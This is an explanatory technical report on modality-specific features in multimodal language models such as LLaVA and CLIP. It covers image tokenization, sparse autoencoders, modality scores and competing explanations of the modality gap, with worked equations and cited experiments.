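# Modality-specific features that persist inside multimodal language models

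## How images enter a language model, and what "modality-specific" means

A multimodal language model accepts text and at least one other kind of input, such as images or sound. Each kind of input is called a modality. The main type, the vision-language model, takes images and text and produces text. People use it to caption photographs or to answer questions about charts and scanned documents. The model turns an image into a series of vectors (ordered lists of numbers) and passes them through the same layers as the vectors that stand for words. Some of what it computes about a picture of a cat matches what it computes about the word "cat". Modality-specific features are the parts that don't match and stay tied to one kind of input, even deep in the network.

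### From photograph to image tokens

Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) presented LLaVA, an open vision-language model, in *Visual Instruction Tuning*. A user can give it a photograph of a striped cat on a sofa and ask, "What is on the sofa?" Many interpretability researchers have since analyzed the model. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) treats LLaVA's design as the minimal template for all models of this kind: a strong image encoder, a conversational language model, and a shallow network between them.

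The later version, LLaVA-1.5, pads the photograph to a square and resizes it to 336 × 336 pixels, according to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026). It then divides the image into a 24 × 24 grid of 576 patches, each 14 × 14 pixels. The cat might cover forty of these patches.

An image encoder, usually trained beforehand, turns each patch into a vector. LLaVA uses the image encoder from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. Inside the encoder, each patch can use information from all the others, so the vector for a patch showing a cat's ear may already contain information about the rest of the cat. These vectors are the wrong length for the language model, so a small trained network called the connector maps them to the right length. The connector was a single matrix in the first LLaVA and has two layers in LLaVA-1.5. Some models also reduce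 the number of vectors at this stage. For example, InternVL3.5 divides a 448 × 448 pixel image into a 32 × 32 grid and merges each block of four neighbours, which leaves 256 vectors.

The vectors that come out of the connector are image tokens. Words arrive by another route. A tokenizer splits the question into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model looks up each token in a table of word embeddings. The token "cat" therefore enters as the same vector every time, while two patches of cat fur almost never enter as the same vector. The model then places the two series end to end:

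$$X = [\,p_1, \dots, p_N,\; e_1, \dots, e_M\,], \qquad p_i = C(v_i), \qquad e_j = E(t_j)$$

Here $v_i$ is the encoder's vector for patch $i$, $C$ is the connector, $t_j$ is the $j$-th text token and $E$ is the embedding table. With 576 patches and an eight-token question, the language model receives 584 vectors of equal length and applies the same weights at every position.

Each layer then updates each position. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, write the update as

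$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

where $h_i^{l}$ is the state at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{l}$ is what attention brings in from other positions, and $f_i^{l}$ is what the feed-forward part computes from the position's own state. Attention in a language model only looks back. When the photograph comes first, the words of the question can draw on the cat, but the image tokens cannot draw on the question.

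The training matters as much as the wiring. Liu and colleagues first trained the connector alone, on 595,000 image–caption pairs, and kept the encoder and the language model fixed. They then trained the connector and the language model together on conversations about images, with the encoder still fixed. In both stages the loss, the quantity that training reduces, covers only text. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LATENTLENS*, give it for captions as

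$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, \text{image})$$

with the sum running over the words $y_t$ of the caption. Any image tokens from which the language model can predict the right caption will do. No term in the loss pulls the image token for a patch of cat towards the word embedding for "cat".

### Basic concepts

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) called the running vector at each position the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so the stream is the sum of the original embedding and the output of every layer so far. At the word "sofa" in the question, the stream starts as that word's embedding. Some layers later, it may also contain information about the cat that attention has copied from the image tokens.

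A feature is a direction in the space of these vectors that represents one property of the input. If striped things push the stream along a direction $v$ and plain things do not, $v$ is a feature for stripes, and the dot product $h \cdot v$ roughly measures how strongly the state $h$ represents stripes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, points out that authors use "feature" and "concept" inconsistently. A neuron is a single unit in a feed-forward layer, and its activation is a single number. One neuron might reach 4 on patches of fur and stay near 0 on everything else. A feature need not match any one neuron, since its direction can spread over hundreds of them.

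Cosine similarity measures how nearly two vectors point the same way, whatever their lengths:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. The perpendicular vectors (3, 4) and (−4, 3) have a cosine similarity of 0.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal states while the model stays fixed. For example, a researcher could collect the states at thousands of cat patches, label them "striped" or "plain", and fit the straight boundary that best divides them. If the probe succeeds on new photographs, the states contain the information. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* stresses that finding out whether the model uses that information requires an intervention.

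The simplest intervention is ablation, which means overwriting part of the model's internal state and seeing what changes. Neo and colleagues replaced the image tokens covering an object with the average image token from 50,000 photographs, then asked the model whether the object was in the picture. A change from "Yes" to "No" would mean that the answer depended on those tokens. They used an average instead of zeros because image tokens typically have much larger norms than text tokens, so a vector of zeros would be unlike anything the model had processed.

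Unlike ablation, steering adds to $h$. The researcher chooses a direction $v$ and a strength $\alpha$, and replaces $h$ with $h + \alpha v$. If adding the "stripes" direction makes the model describe a plain cat as striped, the direction affects the output. This doesn't establish the mechanism the model normally uses, because a large enough $\alpha$ can change the output through a process that never occurs without steering.

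Probes and steering need a property that someone has thought of in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not, and *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) draws the same contrast between supervised probes and unsupervised dictionaries. An SAE is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. In the version of *Line of Sight* (2025), which works on the residual stream of a vision-language model, the SAE turns a state $x$ into a list of strengths $z$, most of them zero, and rebuilds $x$ from them:

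$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz, \qquad \text{minimise } \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, the columns of $D$ are the dictionary entries, and the last term penalises using many entries at once. For a patch showing the cat's flank, perhaps three entries out of thousands are active, with values of 2.1, 1.4 and 0.6. Researchers then look at which other inputs activate each entry most and guess a label for it, in this case "fur", "stripes" and "indoor light". The dictionary depends heavily on the training data, so *Line of Sight* balanced the number of image and text tokens in it.

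### Three meanings of "modality-specific"

"Modality-specific" covers three claims, about response, direction and content. The photograph of the striped cat and the words "striped cat" show how one claim can be true without another.

The claim about response is that a neuron or dictionary entry, called a single-modality feature, is active almost only on images or almost only on text. Suppose the model represents "striped" along the same direction for a photograph and for words, with strength 5 for the photograph and 2 for the words, and a dictionary entry for that direction activates only above 3. The entry activates for the photograph but not for the words, so by response it is an image feature, even though both inputs carry the information along the same direction. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*,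 describe a version of this in CLIP and similar models, where an entry can activate on one modality although its direction barely distinguishes images from text.

The claim about direction is that one concept has two directions, one for each modality. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, write the vector $x$ of an image and the vector $y$ of its caption as

$$x = \sum_i z_i \phi_i, \qquad y = \sum_i z_i \psi_i$$

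The strengths $z_i$ are the same in both sums, but concept $i$ has the direction $\phi_i$ in images and $\psi_i$ in text. Suppose the two directions for "striped" have a cosine similarity of 0.6, an angle of about 53 degrees. A neuron whose input weights point midway between them has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with each, so it responds equally to the photograph and the words. The directions differ, but the neuron isn't specific to either modality and no information is missing from either input. Lee and colleagues count any difference between $\phi_i$ and $\psi_i$. That condition is easy to meet, so the size of the angle is more interesting. In their example from CLIP, a pair of features for baseball had a cosine similarity of 0.58.

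The claim about content is that one input carries information with no counterpart in the other. The photograph shows where each stripe falls and how wide it is, which the two words leave out, while their spelling and order are missing from the photograph. Content can differ in this way even when the two modalities share every feature. If the model records the stripes through features such as "narrow", "dark" and "left side", all of which also respond to text along the same directions, nothing in the caption corresponds to the particular combination of feature strengths for this cat.

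The claim that content is modality-specific is also the one that depends most on what one compares. "A grey cat with narrow dark stripes on its left flank" includes some of what "striped cat" left out, and a longer description would include more. Saying that an image's content has no counterpart in text therefore means different things depending on whether "text" covers only the captions a model was trained on or any caption a person could write.

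The three can cause one another. For instance, if the two directions for "striped" differ, a large enough sparse autoencoder can reconstruct the activations best by giving each direction its own entry, which produces two single-modality features.

### A score for single-modality features

Papadimitriou and colleagues measure response with a modality score. For dictionary entry $i$ it is

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\bar{z}_i^{\,\text{image}}}{\bar{z}_i^{\,\text{image}} + \bar{z}_i^{\,\text{text}}}$$

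where each $\bar{z}_i$ is the entry's average activation on inputs of that modality. A score near 1 means that the entry is active almost only on images, a score near 0 almost only on text, and a score near ½ that it responds to both. Take an invented feature for tabby fur, with an average activation of 1.8 on images and 0.2 on text. Its score is 1.8 / 2.0 = 0.9. An invented feature for cats in general, with 0.6 on images and 0.9 on text, scores 0.6 / 1.5 = 0.4.

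The score is a ratio, so it doesn't show how strongly an entry activates. An entry whose activation averages 0.0018 on images and 0.0002 on text also scores 0.9, though it contributes almost nothing to any reconstruction. Papadimitriou and colleagues therefore show their scores twice, once with all entries counted equally and once weighted by average activation.

Unequal numbers of images and captions can also distort the result. Suppose a data set has 100 images with five captions each, and a feature has an activation of 1 on every image and caption. Summing the activations instead of averaging them gives a score of 100 / 600, or 0.17, so the feature looks like a text feature even though it responds equally to both. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) used five captions per image and scaled the text activations by one fifth to correct for this.

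*Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment* (2025) computes the ratio for each image–text pair and then averages the ratios. It labels a feature image-dominant or text-dominant if the feature's score is more than one standard deviation from the mean of all features. These labels are relative, so a model whose features all scored between 0.45 and 0.55 could still have "image-dominant" ones. None of these versions of the ratio measures direction or content.

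### Why findings about CLIP do not carry over automatically

Much of this apparatus comes from work on dual-encoder models, the best known of which is CLIP. A dual-encoder model has one network for images and another for text. Each network produces a single vector, and training makes the vectors similar for matching images and captions and dissimilar for mismatched pairs. These models are good for searching a photo library, but they cannot generate text. Lee and colleagues and Papadimitriou and colleagues both call them "vision-language models", which can be confusing. Lin, Basu and colleagues (2025) distinguish them from generative models in *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models*. In this report, "vision-language model" means only a language model that accepts images.

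CLIP is trained with a loss that directly compares image vectors with text vectors, so any modality gap (the distance between the regions that image and text vectors occupy) persists despite that comparison. LLaVA's loss doesn't compare them, so a gap of the same size in the two models could easily have different causes.

CLIP and LLaVA also use different vectors. CLIP matches one summary vector per image with one per caption, whereas LLaVA takes the grid of patch vectors from around the encoder's last layer, which CLIP's training did not compare with captions, and sends them through a connector. CLIP also processes images and text separately until the final comparison. In a language model they share dozens of layers, so a separation at the input can shrink or grow with depth, and attention can move information between them.

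Findings about CLIP are still useful as hypotheses, especially because LLaVA and many similar models use its image encoder. A quirk of CLIP's image vectors may well persist through the connector, but researchers have to check this by measuring it after the connector.

Researchers have three main explanations for the separation inside language models. The first is that it is left over from how the models are built, because the encoder and the language model are trained separately and the connector only has to produce good captions, which doesn't require image tokens to resemble word embeddings. The second is that images carry information that captions leave out, and a model that needs this information must keep it somewhere. The third, which rests largely on the work of Krojer and colleagues, is that image tokens are closer to language than they appear, and much of the apparent distance comes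 from comparing them with isolated vocabulary items instead of with words in a sentence.

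## First view: the separation is left over from how models are built

According to the first view, the separation is a side effect of how models are built. If separate training and a loss on text fully explain it, building a model differently should change the separation, and removing it should not hurt the model's performance. The argument began with dual-encoder models such as CLIP, and most of the evidence still comes from them.

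### Two encoders, two cones

*Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) was the first paper to describe the modality gap, which it found in models such as CLIP. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) reports that CLIP-style models still often show this gap.

Their explanation starts before any training. A deep network sends all its inputs into a narrow cone, meaning that its output vectors point in similar directions, and this happens even with random weights. A simplified calculation shows why. Take two inputs at an angle θ and pass both through a very wide layer of random weights followed by ReLU. The angle θ′ between the outputs satisfies

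$$\cos\theta' = \frac{\sin\theta + (\pi-\theta)\cos\theta}{\pi}$$

Two unrelated inputs have a cosine similarity of 0. After one ReLU layer, their similarity is 1/π, or about 0.32, because ReLU leaves no negative numbers to cancel the positive ones in the dot product. It is 0.49 after a second layer and 0.60 after a third. Real encoders have other components, so their numbers differ, but they show the same drift towards a common direction.

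The random weights also determine where the cone points. CLIP's two encoders start with different random weights, so images and captions begin in different cones. *Mind the Gap* rules out differences in the data or in the encoders' architecture as the fundamental cause.

Contrastive training could in principle bring the cones together. For a batch of $N$ matching pairs, let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity of image $i$ and caption $j$. The image-to-caption half of the loss is

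$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

where the temperature $\tau$ controls how much small differences in similarity matter. Adding the same constant to every $s_{ij}$ multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number, so the loss stays the same. Matching pairs at 0.3 and mismatched pairs at 0.1 are therefore exactly as good as 0.9 and 0.7. With $\tau = 0.01$, that difference of 0.2 already gives the right caption about 500 million times the weight of a wrong one, and training has almost nothing left to correct. Liang and colleagues make a stronger claim, that contrastive training actively holds the modalities a certain distance apart and that the distance depends on the temperature.

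Later papers disagree about which part of this explanation matters. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) describes a simulation of an ideal case without the causes that earlier papers had proposed, including the separate cones. The gap still existed at the end of training, and the paper concludes that the contrastive loss itself produces it. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other possible causes, including mismatched pairs, insufficient training and captions that omit information. It also notes that most of these explanations are based on numerical examples with few data pairs.

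Whether initialisation or the contrastive loss causes the separation in CLIP hardly affects the first view, since both are part of how the model is built. The distinction matters a great deal for language models, because LLaVA's training has no contrastive loss that could explain the separation.

### Why a loss on text leaves image tokens where they are

Proponents argue that the separation persists in language models because it doesn't affect the training loss. Training can change the connector only through the connector's effect on the predicted words. If shifting every image token along some direction $u$ leaves those predictions unchanged, the gradient along $u$ is zero, and any offset the image tokens had in that direction at the start of training remains at the end.

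The single-matrix connector of the first LLaVA makes such an offset easy to trace. If the image encoder's vectors lie in a cone, each one is a common part $m$ plus a part $d_i$ of its own, and the connector turns it into

$$p_i = W(m + d_i) + b = (Wm + b) + W d_i$$

Every image token from every photograph contains the same vector $Wm + b$. The average word embedding comes from an unrelated training run on text, so the two would match only by coincidence. On this account, much of the gap between image tokens and word embeddings at the input should be a constant vector.

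The loss does place some constraint on where image tokens lie. While the connector trains alone, the language model is fixed and has only ever processed text, so the connector must produce image tokens that the model's layers can use. But a layer can use a vector far from every word embedding, as long as the vector has the right dot products with the layer's weights. In the next stage, the language model trains too and can adapt to wherever the image tokens are.

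This is a good argument that training permits a separation, but a weaker one that the separation has no use. If training leaves a model free to keep an offset, the model could also use it to store something useful, such as a marker that the input is an image.

### Changing only how images enter

A direct test would build the same model in different ways and compare the results. Suharitdamrong, Alex and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM*. They kept the image encoder, the language models and the training data the same and changed how the image reaches the language model.

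One of the three designs is LLaVA's, which places image tokens in the input sequence next to the words. The other two inject the image layer by layer. Each layer has its own connector, which projects the encoder's output, and the text positions attend to the result. One of these designs adds cross-attention blocks for this, with learned gates that start at zero. The other adds the image vectors to the keys and values of the language model's ordinary attention. Suharitdamrong and colleagues trained the encoder, connectors and language model together, using language models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

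They then projected the image and text states of the 0.5-billion-parameter model onto three principal components, the directions along which the states vary most. When image tokens were in the sequence, the image and text states occupied separate narrow cones in the middle layers and merged by the final layers. In both layer-by-layer designs, the image vectors stayed apart from the text at every depth.

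The result fits the first view well, since the separation depended on how images were connected to the language model. But it was nearly inevitable, because in the layer-by-layer designs no layer of the language model rewrites the image vectors, so nothing could move them towards text. The accuracy results are more informative. The design that injects images into ordinary attention came close to the in-sequence design on most benchmarks and occasionally beat it. A language model can evidently make good use of image vectors that never move close to its text vectors, which explains why training would do little to close the gap.

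The layer-by-layer designs fell behind on video and on reading text in images, but the separation of images from text may not be the reason. Their image vectors also can't exchange information with one another inside the language model, which makes it harder to recognize characters that span several patches or events that span several frames.

Another experiment by Suharitdamrong and colleagues fits the first view less well. In the in-sequence model, image tokens gained fine spatial detail through the early and middle layers, particularly for documents and charts, and lost much of it near the end. When the researchers filtered out the finest detail at different depths, accuracy fell most on text-reading and chart tasks, and most of the loss came from filtering the middle layers. So the image tokens carry visual detail that the model needs while they are in their own cone. That doesn't show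 that the model uses the distance between the cones, since the detail could survive a shift of the whole cone. But it does show that some of what stays visual is useful, even if the separation itself is not.

Image and text may not have fully merged, because representations that overlap in three components may still be easy to tell apart in the hundreds of other dimensions. The model also produces its answer at text positions and doesn't use the last layer's output at image tokens, so whether image and text overlap in that layer doesn't affect the answer.

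### The one-tokenizer argument

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap No More*, turn the first view into a theorem. They compare a modular design, which has a separate encoder and connector, with a native design, which has one vocabulary and one embedding table for every modality. They measure the gap between modalities A and B at layer $l$ as

$$\Delta^{(l)} = \frac{\lVert c_A^{(l)} - c_B^{(l)} \rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left((\sigma_A^{(l)})^2 + (\sigma_B^{(l)})^2\right)}}$$

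where $c$ is the average vector of a modality and $\sigma^2$ its variance. Dividing by the spread prevents a model with larger vectors from appearing to have a larger gap.

Their lemma concerns the embedding layer. It states that the expected gap is positive in a modular design and tends to zero in a native design as both vocabularies grow without limit. The proof assumes that all embeddings are independent draws from Gaussian distributions. In a modular design the two modalities have distributions with means $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, and in a native design they share one distribution. With $|V_A|$ and $|V_B|$ tokens in $d$ dimensions, the expected squared distance between the averages is

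$$\mathbb{E}\lVert c_A - c_B \rVert^2 = \lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2 + d\left(\frac{\sigma_A^2}{|V_A|} + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{|V_B|}\right)$$

In the native design, the first term is zero and the second shrinks as the vocabularies grow. With the experiment's vocabularies of about 150,000 text tokens and 15,625 DNA tokens, the average text and DNA embeddings would differ by less than one percent of a typical embedding's distance from its vocabulary's average.

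The algebra is correct, but the contrast between the designs comes entirely from the first term, which the proof assumes rather than derives. Li and colleagues write that modular embeddings "generally exhibit shifted means". If a connector produced image tokens with the same average as the word embeddings, the formula would give the modular design a gap of zero in the limit too. The lemma therefore restates the first view in symbols and adds no new reason to believe it.

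A theorem then extends the result to all later layers. It relies on Lipschitz continuity, which means that a layer can increase the distance between two inputs by at most a fixed factor $B$. According to the proof, averages that start at the same point stay together. But this step treats the average of a layer's outputs as the layer's output for the average input, and the two can differ when the layer is nonlinear. Suppose modality A consists of the numbers −1 and 1, and modality B only of 0. Both averages are 0. After ReLU, which is Lipschitz with $B = 1$, modality A becomes 0 and 1, with an average of ½, while modality B's average is still 0.

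At initialisation, the lemma's assumptions rule out this example because A and B share a whole distribution, not just an average. They no longer rule it out once training gives the two modalities different embeddings. For modular designs, the theorem guarantees only that the gap stays above zero, however small. It is therefore compatible with the merging that Suharitdamrong and colleagues observed, although Li and colleagues describe the initial gap as "strictly preserved".

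A result about initialisation is little evidence about the trained model unless the gap between modalities has no effect on the loss, which is the point in dispute. If telling the modalities apart helps prediction, training can open a gap in a model that began without one. A trained native model is therefore a useful test case, because a gap there could not be left over from a separate encoder.

Li and colleagues tested their design on DNA and text, which avoids the noise of turning images into discrete tokens. They added DNA tokens, each standing for six letters of sequence, to the language model Qwen3-1.7B. Its text embeddings were pretrained, so they were no longer the random draws that the lemma requires. The gap at the input was smaller than in the modular models, though not zero. Halfway through the network, DNA and text overlapped almost completely in a plot of two principal components,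 while the modular models still showed separate clusters. On a test of predicting diseases from gene variants, the native model reached 99.3% accuracy, against 88.4% for BioReason, an existing modular model, and 87.5% for SeqCLIP, a modular baseline with additional contrastive training.

The smaller gap probably does not explain this difference, because the researchers trained all parameters of the native model but only a small low-rank update in SeqCLIP. When they kept the new DNA embeddings fixed at their starting values and trained the rest, accuracy fell to 86.8%, below both modular models. That variant also had a single embedding table, so sharing a table was not enough to produce the advantage, which depended on how training changed the DNA embeddings.

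### Removing the single-modality entries

If the separation is only left over from how models are built, removing it should not hurt performance. Earlier attempts in dual-encoder models gave conflicting results. Liang and colleagues reported that changing the size of the gap could improve accuracy and fairness in zero-shot classification, where CLIP sorts images into categories by comparing them with written descriptions. But *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* cites two studies, including Liang's, in which narrowing the gap after training sometimes lowered performance.

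Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, argue that such attempts removed the wrong thing. They begin with what they call the Iso-Energy Assumption: a concept that images and text truly share should have the same energy in both, where energy is the average squared activation. For dictionary entry $k$, with activation $z_k$, this means

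$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}[z_k^2] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}[z_k^2]$$

The assumption is too strict if taken literally. If sky is visible in 40 of 100 photographs and only 4 of the captions mention it, a shared "sky" entry has ten times as much energy in images as in captions. Dhimoïla and colleagues apply the assumption loosely. They compute the modality score from energy instead of average activation, and count an entry as shared if it scores between 0.05 and 0.95. The sky entry scores 0.91, so it counts as shared. They report that the exact threshold matters little, because most entries score close to 0, ½ or 1.

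To find shared entries they train an aligned SAE. It has the usual reconstruction loss plus a small reward when an image and its caption activate the same entries:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} - \beta \cdot \frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b} \cos\left(z_i^{\text{image}}, z_i^{\text{text}}\right)$$

Here $b$ is the number of pairs in a batch and $\beta$ is around 0.0001. Such a reward might create shared entries that aren't really there, so they first tested it on artificial data where the true concepts were known. When the concepts had different directions in the two modalities, the ordinary and the aligned SAE recovered them equally well. When the concepts were identical, the ordinary SAE mostly failed and produced false single-modality entries. The aligned SAE did better, although its activations matched the true ones only moderately, with an average cosine similarity of 0.52, compared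 with 0.29 for the ordinary SAE.

On CLIP and five similar models, the aligned SAE had many shared entries with moderate energy and a few single-modality entries with very high energy. Those few were nearly identical, with an average cosine similarity above 0.9, and never activated at the same time. They act like one constant vector added to every image and another added to every caption, similar to the constant offset expected in language models under the connector argument.

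Dhimoïla and colleagues then set all single-modality entries to zero and rebuilt the embeddings. In CLIP, the distance between the average image and the average caption fell from 0.72 to 0.04. The Wasserstein distance, which compares the whole distributions, fell from 0.68 to 0.36, so the two distributions moved much closer but did not become identical. They write in the abstract that this "collapses the gap without harming performance", but the detailed results are more mixed. The table gives the share of correct first choices. Its last column shows the results of centring, a simpler treatment that subtracts each modality's average and leaves every entry in place.

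| Task | CLIP, all entries | CLIP, single-modality entries removed | Average change over six models | Average change with centring instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching images and captions (LAION) | 0.882 | 0.760 | −0.026 | +0.010 |
| Matching images and captions (COCO) | 0.534 | 0.430 | −0.052 | +0.004 |
| Zero-shot classification (ImageNet) | 0.350 | 0.340 | +0.007 | +0.020 |

"Without harming performance" holds for classification but not for CLIP's retrieval, which lost 10 to 12 percentage points, although most of the other models lost much less. The baseline is also low, because rebuilding embeddings from the dictionary already discards a lot of information. CLIP's score on the ImageNet task falls from 0.60 with the original embeddings to 0.35 with the rebuilt ones, even with every dictionary entry kept.

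Centring is the better evidence for the first view. It almost eliminates the distance between the averages on LAION, and average performance rises slightly on all three tasks. A constant offset can't affect retrieval if it has the same dot product with every candidate, because it then changes all scores equally and the ranking stays the same. The older method of Liang and colleagues also subtracts the averages but then adds their midpoint back to everything, and in the same comparison it reduced LAION retrieval by 0.084. That may explain part of the earlier conflict.

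For the other single-modality entries, though, the choice of tasks limits what the experiment could find. Some of the image-only entries respond to badly cropped pictures, logos or electronic devices. Matching a photograph with its caption requires only what the caption mentions, and captions rarely mention bad cropping. Zero-shot classification compares the image with written descriptions of each category, so it also depends only on what text can express. The two tasks could therefore reveal accidental damage to shared information, as CLIP's retrieval scores probably do, but not the loss of information that only the image contained.

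Dhimoïla and colleagues included one task that matches images with images. In FashionIQ, a query combines a photograph of a garment with a phrase such as "is not red but blue", and the model must find the photograph of the altered garment. Removing single-modality entries raised recall slightly in all six models, from 0.794 to 0.812 in the best case. But they removed those entries only from the phrase, not from the photographs. The experiment shows that text-only entries are not needed when text modifies an image, but it did not test whether image-only entries are.

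A better test would train a classifier on the filtered image embeddings alone to predict cropping, texture or position. Dhimoïla and colleagues trained a classifier to predict ImageNet categories from CLIP's original embeddings, and it scored 0.75, well above the 0.60 for zero-shot classification using text. For filtered embeddings, they report only retrieval and zero-shot accuracy. Their results also don't show whether the same structure exists in models that generate text, where a user can ask about details that no caption would have included.

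## Second view: images carry information that captions leave out

The second view starts from the details that captions leave out. A photograph of a bowl shows its glaze, its chips and its place on the table, while the caption may be just "a bowl". If a model keeps what the photograph shows, some of its features will match nothing in the caption, however the model is built. Unlike the first view, the second therefore predicts that fuller captions will shrink the separation, and that a model with one embedding table for all its inputs will still develop a separation.

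### Counting the bits

Suppose a collection of pictures shows eight kinds of object in four textures, and all 32 combinations are equally likely. The object accounts for 3 bits (log₂ 8) and the texture for 2 bits (log₂ 4), so each picture carries 5 bits. The captions always name the object but name the texture only one time in ten. On average, a caption then tells a reader this much about its picture:

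$$I(\text{image};\text{caption}) = 3 + 0.1 \times 2 = 3.2 \text{ bits}$$

The other 1.8 bits are only in the image, though that number depends on how many captions there are. If five people each write a caption independently, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them names the texture. Together, the five captions carry 3.8 bits, which leaves 1.2 bits only in the image. *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (2024) similarly counts information as relevant if any of an image's captions describes it.

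Contrastive training rewards an encoder only for information that images and captions share. Lowering the loss raises a lower bound on the information shared by image and caption vectors, which here can't exceed 3.2 bits. An image vector that records only the object already shares 3 bits with the caption vector. Recording the texture too adds 2 bits to the image vector but only 0.2 bits to the shared information. Because the picture doesn't indicate whether its caption will name the texture, the encoder must record the texture of every picture to gain the full 0.2 bits. An encoder with enough capacity will therefore keep all 5 bits, while one with too little will drop texture long before it drops objects. If no caption ever named the texture, the loss would neither reward nor penalize keeping it.

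Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Multimodal Representations through an Information Bottleneck*, tested that last case using simple images with known factors such as shape, size and colour. One encoder received the image and the other received a list of its factors with one missing. After contrastive training, they trained a linear classifier to recover the missing factor from the image vectors. The classifier eliminated 69% of the uncertainty about object colour in one data set and 54% in another, where 0% would be expected if training had removed the factor. The figure was 8 to 16% for location and 9 to 77% for shape. The vectors kept less of the missing factor when the encoder was deeper or the temperature was higher. Even an untrained network lets some colour through, so these figures show that the information survived, not that training selected it.

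The result is less favourable when the vectors have too few dimensions to hold everything. Thoreau, Levillain and Derksen (2025), in *Can multimodal representation learning by alignment preserve modality-specific information?*, prove that aligning two linear encoders can destroy information that only one modality has, because the number of dimensions is fixed and predicting the other modality uses some of them. They also trained nonlinear encoders on two sets of pictures that shared shapes, with textures specific to one set and colours specific to the other. The more strongly they weighted alignment, the worse the encoders predicted these textures and colours, although small weights made no significant difference. On real satellite data, alignment had no effect on accuracy. The proof assumes a regression loss for alignment, so it does not apply directly to CLIP, which uses a contrastive loss.

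### Information imbalance and the modality gap

The mismatch between images and captions may also push their embeddings apart. In *Two Effects, One Trigger*, Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) call this mismatch information imbalance and argue that it is the main cause of the modality gap in dual-encoder models.

On this view, the image vector for a striped bowl has to match the caption "bowl" nine times in ten and "striped bowl" the rest of the time. It cannot coincide with both, which limits how similar matching pairs can become. Once training reaches that limit, it can lower the loss only by making mismatched pairs less similar. A mismatched pair in CLIP's loss always consists of one image and one caption, so this pushes all the images away from all the captions.

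To test the idea, Schrodi and colleagues built a data set of handwritten digits that vary in stroke thickness, swelling, fractures, size and colour, with captions such as "1-large-blue". They kept the images the same and varied how many of the five attributes each caption named, from one to all five. They then trained small CLIP models on each version. As the captions named more attributes, the gap shrank and accuracy rose. With complete captions, training closed the gap even when it was large at the start, which is strong evidence against Liang and colleagues' explanation.

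Fuller captions also gave a smaller gap with real photographs. Schrodi and colleagues trained three CLIP models on about nine million images from the web, one with full captions, one with half of each caption and one with a quarter. Cutting a caption also breaks its grammar, which could itself affect the gap, but the digit captions have no grammar to break and gave the same result.

Another experiment tested the rival claim, from *It's Not a Modality Gap*, that the contrastive loss produces the gap by itself. Both encoders received the same images and started with the same weights, so there was no difference between the modalities. After training, the distance between the encoders' average embeddings was 0.06. When one encoder received a randomly cropped version of the image half of the time, the distance was 0.27. The loss left a small gap on its own, but the information imbalance made it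 more than four times larger in this experiment.

A gap between images and captions can even give the lowest training loss. Schrodi and colleagues placed two images and two captions on a circle, mismatched a third of the training pairs, and searched for the arrangement with the lowest loss. That arrangement left each image 84 degrees from its own caption. In another experiment, they continued training the full-caption model on quarter captions. The gap grew more when they froze the temperature than when they let it change, but the model's predictions ended up similarly uncertain. They conclude that the gap can help a model express uncertainty about what the caption contains.

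These experiments are strong evidence about what causes the gap in dual-encoder models, but they don't show that the gap stores the missing content. The distance between the average image and the average caption is the same for every picture, so it can't encode whether a particular bowl is striped. The mechanism also can't operate inside LLaVA, which has no contrastive loss. LLaVA's training captions are just as incomplete, but any separation that arises in the language model itself needs another explanation.

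### What the image features depict

A more direct way to look for image-only content is to examine individual features. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations*, introduced the Modality Dominance Score for this purpose, and most of the results below come from the later version of their work, *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*. For dimension $d$ of CLIP's output vectors, the score is

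$$R(d) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{|z^{(d)}_{\text{image},i}|}{|z^{(d)}_{\text{image},i}| + |z^{(d)}_{\text{text},i}|}$$

where the sum runs over $M$ image–caption pairs, about 15,000 in their case. A pair with weak activations counts as much as a pair with strong ones. Suppose a feature has activations of 9 on an image and 1 on its caption, and then 0.1 and 0.3 on a second pair. The two ratios are 0.9 and 0.25, so the score is 0.58. Dividing the average image activation by the sum of both averages, as Papadimitriou and colleagues do, gives 0.88.

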